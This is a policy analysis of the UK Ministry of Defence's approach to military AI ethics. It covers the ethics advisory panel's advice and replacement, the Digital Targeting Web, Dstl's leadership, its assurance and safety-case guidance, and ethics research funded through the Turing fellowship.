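This argument is legitimate, but it depends on the software being better. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) accept that algorithms could in theory identify targets more reliably and estimate civilian harm more accurately, but find that this "remains elusive", partly because it requires strong safeguards around the software. The risk of not using AI is therefore a reason to test a system properly rather than hurry it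 into service.

Members also said that ethics should be seen as an enabler, because clear boundaries would let people decide with confidence and so make faster progress. On this view, a team that knows early what it may not build wastes less time, and an operator who knows a system's limits hesitates less within them. Some members probably also had tactics in mind, since they linked the idea to the difficulty of getting a large organisation to learn quickly from Ukraine.

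Other advice was more critical. Members thought AI might reduce people's opportunities to influence a system's output, and wanted the MOD to establish ways for a human to disagree with the machine. They asked for more attention to AI agents and cyber security, and for clearer definitions to prevent "AI washing", or labelling ordinary software as AI. They said the Strategic Defence Review had not sufficiently recognised the MOD's responsibility for shaping laws and norms on military AI, and called this a "missed opportunity".

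### Blanchard on decision support

The guest speaker, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, presented a 2025 paper comparing autonomous weapons with AI-enabled decision support systems. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target itself, while a decision support system sorts information or suggests options, such as possible targets, for a human decision-maker. Armed forces want decision support systems because analysts have far more data than they can read, and could spend their time on harder questions if they didn't have to sort it.

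Blanchard argued that the systems still change how people decide to use force. Many are opaque, and they need large amounts of good data, can fail in unfamiliar surroundings and are open to bias and deliberate deception. As a result, a system may present a civilian as a fighter. That error causes harm only if a human accepts it and acts on it, so Blanchard concluded that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. That depends on their working conditions, what the system allows them to do, and how the military has arranged control over it.

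Members added that debate tends to focus on individual systems and so misses what happens over years. If software designed around the needs of machines also comes to manage legal and ethical checks, human judgement could become secondary without anyone deciding that it should. They also warned that AI used well before a targeting decision can influence it in ways that are hard to see. For example, one program might choose where a drone films, and another might discard most of the footage before an analyst sees any of it. Future doctrine could therefore require forces to track which AI systems informed each smaller step and how people checked those systems.

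Less than three months later, a US missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had been walled off from a neighbouring naval site for at least nine years before the war. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* summarised an investigation by Bloomberg News, whose sources in the Pentagon's inquiry said some American personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, the US military's targeting software. Some had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings when Drone Wars UK wrote. If their account is right, people accepted and acted on bad information in the way Blanchard had described, even though a formal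 rule required a human to decide.

### The AI Expert Advisory Group

There is no record of a twelfth meeting, although the secretariat had agreed to plan regular meetings. Later in 2026, Drone Wars UK reported that the MOD had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and remarked that the MOD apparently preferred experts to ethics.

The remark makes too much of the name. The old panel consisted largely of experts, and a body with "expert" in its title can still advise on ethics. The group's terms of reference and membership would show whether it can do what the panel did: whether ethics is part of its job, whether critics of the MOD sit on it, and whether the public can read its minutes. Drone Wars UK's report covers none of these points.

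The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on 13 November 2026 that the new group had not yet met. By then more than eleven months had passed since the panel's last meeting, longer than any gap between its meetings. Members had asked for more of the MOD's time and got none, in a year when the MOD was making major decisions about AI.

The panel's replacement may have been connected to a wider reorganisation. In a written statement of 23 April 2026, *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (UK Parliament, 2026), the government announced changes to public bodies attached to the MOD. It wanted to strengthen ministerial oversight and reduce duplication while keeping independent expert advice "where it is required". Those aims would fit the decision to replace the panel, but the panel had never been a formal board, so the link is only a guess.

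Meanwhile, the MOD set up Taskforce RAID ("Rapid AI Development") to speed up the adoption of AI. According to Drone Wars UK, it has £100 million and "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". These exemptions show that ministers were most worried about delays caused by financial and procedural controls, but they do not suggest that the taskforce is exempt from the ethics and safety rules in JSP 936. The change of government during 2026 did not alter the direction. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI.

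### Ethics and tempo

The largest of these ambitions is the Digital Targeting Web, meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, by Noah Sylvia, traces it to an MOD announcement in May 2025. The Strategic Defence Review included a pledge of more than a billion pounds towards it, and the government promised a basic working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped to write the review, told MPs in July 2026 that its functions would include "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems", as Drone Wars UK reported. This makes it the kind of decision support system Blanchard had described to the panel.

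In March 2026 the team building it presented slides to industry. One strategic principle on them was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that this misunderstands what safeguards are for. They argue that legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps that take time, so safeguards cannot speed up a targeting cycle, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object.

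The slide can be read more charitably, in a way that is close to the panel's own advice that ethics should be an enabler. Some safeguards save time if people complete them in advance. A no-strike list, which names the places that forces must not attack, spares a commander from working out the status of a hospital in the middle of a battle. But the list saves time because it constrains commanders, ruling out targets so that nobody has to argue about them. The panel had kept constraint in its advice when it called for "clear boundaries", whereas the slide rejects constraint outright. A list prepared in advance also cannot settle a case that nobody foresaw, such as a school that has opened on a former naval site.

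A number of the practitioners whom Tollast and colleagues interviewed were similarly impatient. They doubted that targeting needs such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, because enemies who ignore the rules would gain an advantage from the delay. MOD policy officials were more moderate and talked of increasing speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". The RUSI researchers admit that there is little detailed public evidence on whether the checks in recent wars have been sufficient. According to the UK Defence Journal, their work had support from Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, all companies with an interest in defence technology, although RUSI says it keeps its independence.

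### How much human involvement

Another principle on the same slides, "automation by default, human by exception", is difficult to reconcile with the MOD's public position. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* quotes the department as saying it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and requires "context-appropriate human involvement". The group calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness", much the same objection Moyes made in 2022.

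According to a *Financial Times* article by Charles Clover, quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), rapid advances in drone warfare had also led some government officials to push for human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper, "I always say there must be a human in the loop", but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions for themselves in exceptional circumstances.

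The 2022 policy may already permit more of this than it seems to. The MOD's definition of human involvement covers a system's whole life, so a weapon could strike without a person approving that attack and still comply, if people had set suitable limits beforehand. Making human involvement optional would remove even the need to show that such limits had been set. Tollast and colleagues expect that commanders in a large war will have to delegate most strike decisions, possibly to quite junior officers, and want ministers at least to be more precise about the limits they set.

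## Dstl's chief executives and its work on trustworthy AI

Dstl carries out and commissions research for the MOD, advises it on technology and supports military operations. The government created the agency in July 2001, when it part-privatised an older defence research body. Dstl now has about 4,800 staff, according to its *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026), and AI is one of more than 20 specialisms, alongside explosives forensics, chemical defence and laser weapons.

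Dstl earns most of its money by charging the MOD for this work. Dstl (2025) reported that it had an income of £971 million in the financial year 2024–25 and that 93% of customer payments came from the MOD. It delivered £336 million of research through partners, mainly companies and universities.

### Who the chief executive answers to

Until spring 2025, the chief executive had to satisfy two senior officials. The MOD's Chief Operating Officer was the line manager and held the chief executive to account for running the agency. The Chief Scientific Adviser set the scientific direction and led the commissioning of research. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl): Framework Document, March 2025* (2025) describes both roles. The chief executive also had a standing right of access to the responsible minister, which the panel's external members never had. The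 chief executive had to act if Dstl's board was considering a transaction that he or she thought unethical, but this duty applied to spending in general, not specifically to AI.

In April 2025, Dstl moved into the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the MOD that buys and supports equipment. The MOD's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026) shows that the group was Dstl's sponsor by July 2026. The Permanent Secretary still appoints the chief executive as Accounting Officer, the person who answers for the agency's use of public money.

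In October 2026, the MOD named Anthony Reeves, who came from the consultancy Deloitte, as its first Director General Innovation, in charge of teams from Dstl and three other bodies. EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* puts the combined staff at about 4,800. That is roughly Dstl's own headcount, so most of Dstl presumably falls within the new innovation area. It is unclear whether Dstl's chief executive now reports to Reeves or directly to Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director.

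### Three chief executives since 2018

Gary Aitkenhead took over from David Marsh, the acting chief executive, on 1 January 2018. Dstl's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory appoints new Chief Executive* describes his career in wireless communications at Motorola Solutions and Sepura. At a briefing recorded in The D Group's *Briefing Excerpts*, Aitkenhead predicted that the government's coming review of security and foreign policy would put more emphasis on AI and autonomous vehicles, though this prediction had little to do with ethics.

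Aitkenhead resigned in April 2021, a month after the panel's first meetings, to join a technology company. Doug Umbers, the chief operating officer, ran Dstl for the next ten months and then returned to that role (Markson, 2022, *New Dstl chief exec appointed*). The panel saw the nearly finished principles during those months, but Umbers does not seem to have said anything notable about them in public.

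Paul Hollinshead has been chief executive since February 2022. Dstl's *Chief Executive* lists his earlier posts in energy policy, weapons testing and the nuclear warhead programme. Dstl still named him as chief executive in the summer of 2026, and he probably remains in post in December.

Hollinshead has said little about AI in his recent public statements, and less about its ethics. In the annual report for 2024–25, he wrote that Dstl's expertise had shaped about 80% of the papers behind the Strategic Defence Review. The review called for much greater use of AI, but he did not mention AI in his statement. A year later, in a statement for Dstl's 25th anniversary, he listed AI with lasers and quantum technologies as a future capability. None of the three chief executives is publicly linked to a particular decision on AI ethics.

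Someone running an agency with so many specialisms will leave most technical subjects to its scientists, so this is less damning than it sounds. Steven Meers, who briefed the panel on AI agents, is one of those who speak for Dstl on AI. Andy Bell, the Chief Science and Technology Officer, writes about Dstl's science for a general audience, as in *Science at the heart of UK defence* (Bell, 2025). Others have published research on assurance and ethics under their own names. But outsiders still have almost no evidence of how much the agency's leaders care about trustworthy AI.

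### The biscuit books

Dstl publishes short, non-technical guides for the people it works with in the MOD and elsewhere. It calls them biscuit books because people can dip into them over a cup of tea and a biscuit. One introduces AI and machine learning, and gained nine new sections in 2025, according to Dstl's *Updates* (2025) page. Dstl's *Building Blocks for AI and Autonomy* covers how AI fits into a larger system. Another guide, listed in Knowledge Hub's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2024), covers how analysts can build AI into their decisions.

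Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) is the guide closest to the MOD's five principles. Its foreword separates confidence in an algorithm from confidence in the system that contains it. For example, a drone whose software recognises vehicles very accurately may still be dangerous if it behaves badly when it loses its radio link. Dstl adds that people should supervise even a trustworthy system. Assurance allows them to let the system do more, at less risk.

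*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2021), a technical survey by Rob Ashmore of Dstl with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of the University of York, sets out the steps in more detail. It divides the life of a machine-learning component into four stages and lists the qualities a team should be able to demonstrate at each. The right-hand column below applies this list to an imaginary program that finds military vehicles in drone footage.

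| Stage | Qualities to demonstrate | What a team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Collect footage from the places and heights where the drone will fly, with plenty of civilian vehicles, and check the labels |
| Model learning | Model performs well and is robust, reusable and interpretable | Check that results hold up in dust and rain, and that an analyst can see what led to a label |
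| Model verification | Tests are comprehensive, relevant to the context and comprehensible | Use footage the developers never saw, and report failures in terms a commander can follow |
| Model deployment | Model is fit for purpose, tolerated and adaptable | Check that it runs on the drone's own computer, that the drone copes with a wrong label, and that engineers can update it safely |

In the table, "tolerated" means that the rest of the system can cope when the model makes a mistake, as every model eventually does. A team that shows this doesn't have to prove the model perfect.

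### Building a safety case

Dstl also paid the safety consultancy Adelard to work out how a team could assemble such evidence into an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) contains 135 pages of outline arguments for systems with machine-learning components.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this vehicle will not hit a pedestrian on the test range". The team breaks the claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. One might be that the vehicle detects people at 50 metres, and another that it can stop within 30 metres. The templates cover setting safety requirements, analysing hazards, arguing about the machine-learning component, and dealing with later changes to the system. They also include "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. Here, one might be that the team tested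 detection only in daylight.

One template concerns a safety monitor, a separate component that detects when the system is approaching a dangerous state and intervenes. The vehicle's steering might depend on a neural network that nobody can fully check, while a much simpler device cuts the power whenever something is too close. The team can then base much of its argument on the simple device. This works well for preventing collisions, where distance and speed define the danger, but badly for deciding whether somebody is a civilian, which a simple device cannot do.

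The templates therefore suit the MOD's reliability principle better than its human-centricity principle. A sound safety case can show that a system does what its designers intended, but the decision to use it may still be wrong.

### Taddeo's fellowship

Dstl has funded research on that second problem through an ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Mariarosaria Taddeo, the panel member who told the Lords about this funding, held the fellowship. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, proposed five principles of their own:

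- Justified and overridable uses: defence organisations should have a good reason for handing a task to AI, and people must be able to overrule it.
- Just and transparent systems and processes: the use of AI must respect the ethics of war, and people must be able to trace what went wrong and who was involved.
- Human moral responsibility: responsibility stays with people, even when many of them contributed to an outcome.
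- Meaningful human control: people must keep enough control over a system to limit the harm it can do.
- Reliable AI systems: developers and users must keep checking that a system works as it should.

Taddeo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of use for AI, in rising order of ethical risk: support work such as logistics, hostile acts without physical force such as cyber attacks, and the use of physical force. Lovegrove had wanted roughly this taxonomy from the MOD's principles.

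The two lists overlap on responsibility and reliability. They differ most on human control, which Taddeo and colleagues made a separate principle. Eight months later, the MOD placed it under responsibility. Two of the paper's four authors, David McNeish and Elizabeth Edgar, worked for Dstl, the MOD's own agency, and had therefore supported a firmer position on human control than the MOD adopted.

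### From principles to requirements

Principles this general leave a project team with a lot to work out. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, proposed a method in three steps for an independent ethics board whose members come from different backgrounds. (Alexander Blanchard, who later spoke to the panel about decision support systems, was then a colleague of Taddeo's at the Turing.)

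Suppose the MOD wants software that detects hacked computers on a military network and disconnects them automatically. The board would first divide the software's life into stages, in enough detail to show which decisions have ethical consequences. The stages might be buying, design, training, testing, use and retirement.

It would then turn each principle into requirements for each stage. For example, the principle that people must be able to overrule a system could mean, at the design stage, that an operator can reconnect a computer within seconds. During testing, the team would have to measure how often the software cuts off a healthy machine, so that operators know how often to expect to overrule it. Once the tool was in use, somebody would have to review the log of disconnections and operators' reversals.

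The third step is to set criteria for balancing conflicting principles. Publishing how the software recognises an intruder would serve transparency, but an intruder could use that information to avoid detection. The board might allow operators and auditors, but not the public, to see the rules. If the MOD later wanted the software to attack the intruder's own computers, the balance would change, and the board might insist that a person approve every attack.

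Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas meant the method to be adaptable and replicable. The first two steps could well be replicable, since two competent boards would probably write similar lists of requirements. The third step depends on judgement, so boards with different members could reach different answers about the same tool. The board's independence is therefore essential to the method, and the MOD has not published a plan to create such a board.

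The fellowship also produced *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022), which asked whether anyone can fairly take the blame when such a weapon does something unforeseen. Taddeo and Blanchard argued that people can do so only through a "moral gambit", in which they accept responsibility in advance for wrongs they neither intend nor can predict. If Taddeo and Blanchard are right, having someone sign for a risk does little to satisfy the MOD's principle of responsibility unless that person understands the gambit and freely accepts it.

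### Trials and language models

Dstl's public accounts of its trials cover what the technology did in more detail than how often it went wrong. In April 2023 Dstl organised the first AI trial under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. More than 70 people took part at Upavon in Wiltshire, where drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a group to detect and track military targets. The teams exchanged AI models between countries and retrained some of them while the drones were in flight. The MOD called both achievements world firsts and promised to promote responsible development of AI, but its announcement gave no error rates.

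Retraining a drone's model in flight is useful because an enemy who changes how its vehicles look could otherwise fool the drone until it lands. But it also undermines assurance, because the evidence in a safety case concerns the model the team tested, not the retrained one. The Adelard templates deal with change over time for this reason. A team would need to show in advance that any permitted update leaves the safety claims intact, or have a quick way to test the new model before the drone relies on it.

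More recently, Dstl worked with the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash on large language models for wargaming. Wargames, in which players act out a conflict to test plans, can generate more data than even an experienced team can digest. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* presents research on using the models to summarise this data and help analysts question it. The title overstates the finding, which is only that the models could meet the challenge.

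Wargames inform decisions about what to buy and how to fight, so errors in their summaries matter, even though nobody fires a weapon on the basis of a summary. If a model leaves out the one game in which a plan failed, an analyst who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it. A convincing test would compare the summaries with the conclusions of analysts who had read everything, and count the important events that each missed. Time saved is easier to measure, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the MOD should trust the summaries.

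### Who pays for the ethics research

In 2023 Lord Browne asked Taddeo whether the MOD funded academics on its panel. The same question applies to this whole body of work. Dstl helps to develop military AI and also pays for research into whether and how the armed forces may use it. The Chief Scientific Adviser was responsible for commissioning research and also chaired the panel's last recorded meeting.

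The papers support Taddeo's assurance to the Lords that the conflict was no secret. In the 2021 paper, Taddeo and colleagues disclose that the Dstl fellowship funded her work and Blanchard's, and say that the contents do not represent the MOD's views or policy. Dstl does not seem to have answered the objection directly. The closest to an official answer is the MOD's *Annual Statement of Compliance with the Concordat to Support Research Integrity (2025-2026)*, which commits all defence-funded research to a national code of good practice. That code is meant to prevent dishonest research, but the objection is mainly about honest researchers who depend on an interested party.

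The content of the papers is a better defence of their independence. Researchers who wanted to please the MOD would probably not have made human control a separate principle, proposed an independent board to judge the ministry's projects, or argued that taking responsibility for autonomous weapons means accepting a moral gamble. Dstl let its own staff co-write the proposal on human control, and there is no sign that it dictated the papers' conclusions.

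Funding can still influence which questions researchers ask. Most of the fellowship's work concerns how to use AI ethically in defence, which is what a defence ministry needs to know. A funder with no stake in the answer might have paid for more research on which uses to give up, or on what happened to people harmed by AI-assisted attacks. Researchers who depend on one funder are also vulnerable to ordinary budget cuts. Dstl's spending on outside research fell from £461 million to £336 million in one year because the MOD was short of money. Dstl did not publish a separate figure for ethics, but cuts like this could quickly shrink a field that relies on one customer, even if nobody intended to silence it.

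Refusing the money would also have drawbacks, because academics outside defence rarely see how the armed forces build and test these systems. McNeish and Edgar presumably brought knowledge that Taddeo and Blanchard could not have found in published work. A more practical remedy would be for a research council, which does not develop weapons, to fund some of the work. Public money from outside the MOD has already supported ATRACT, the battlefield medicine project.
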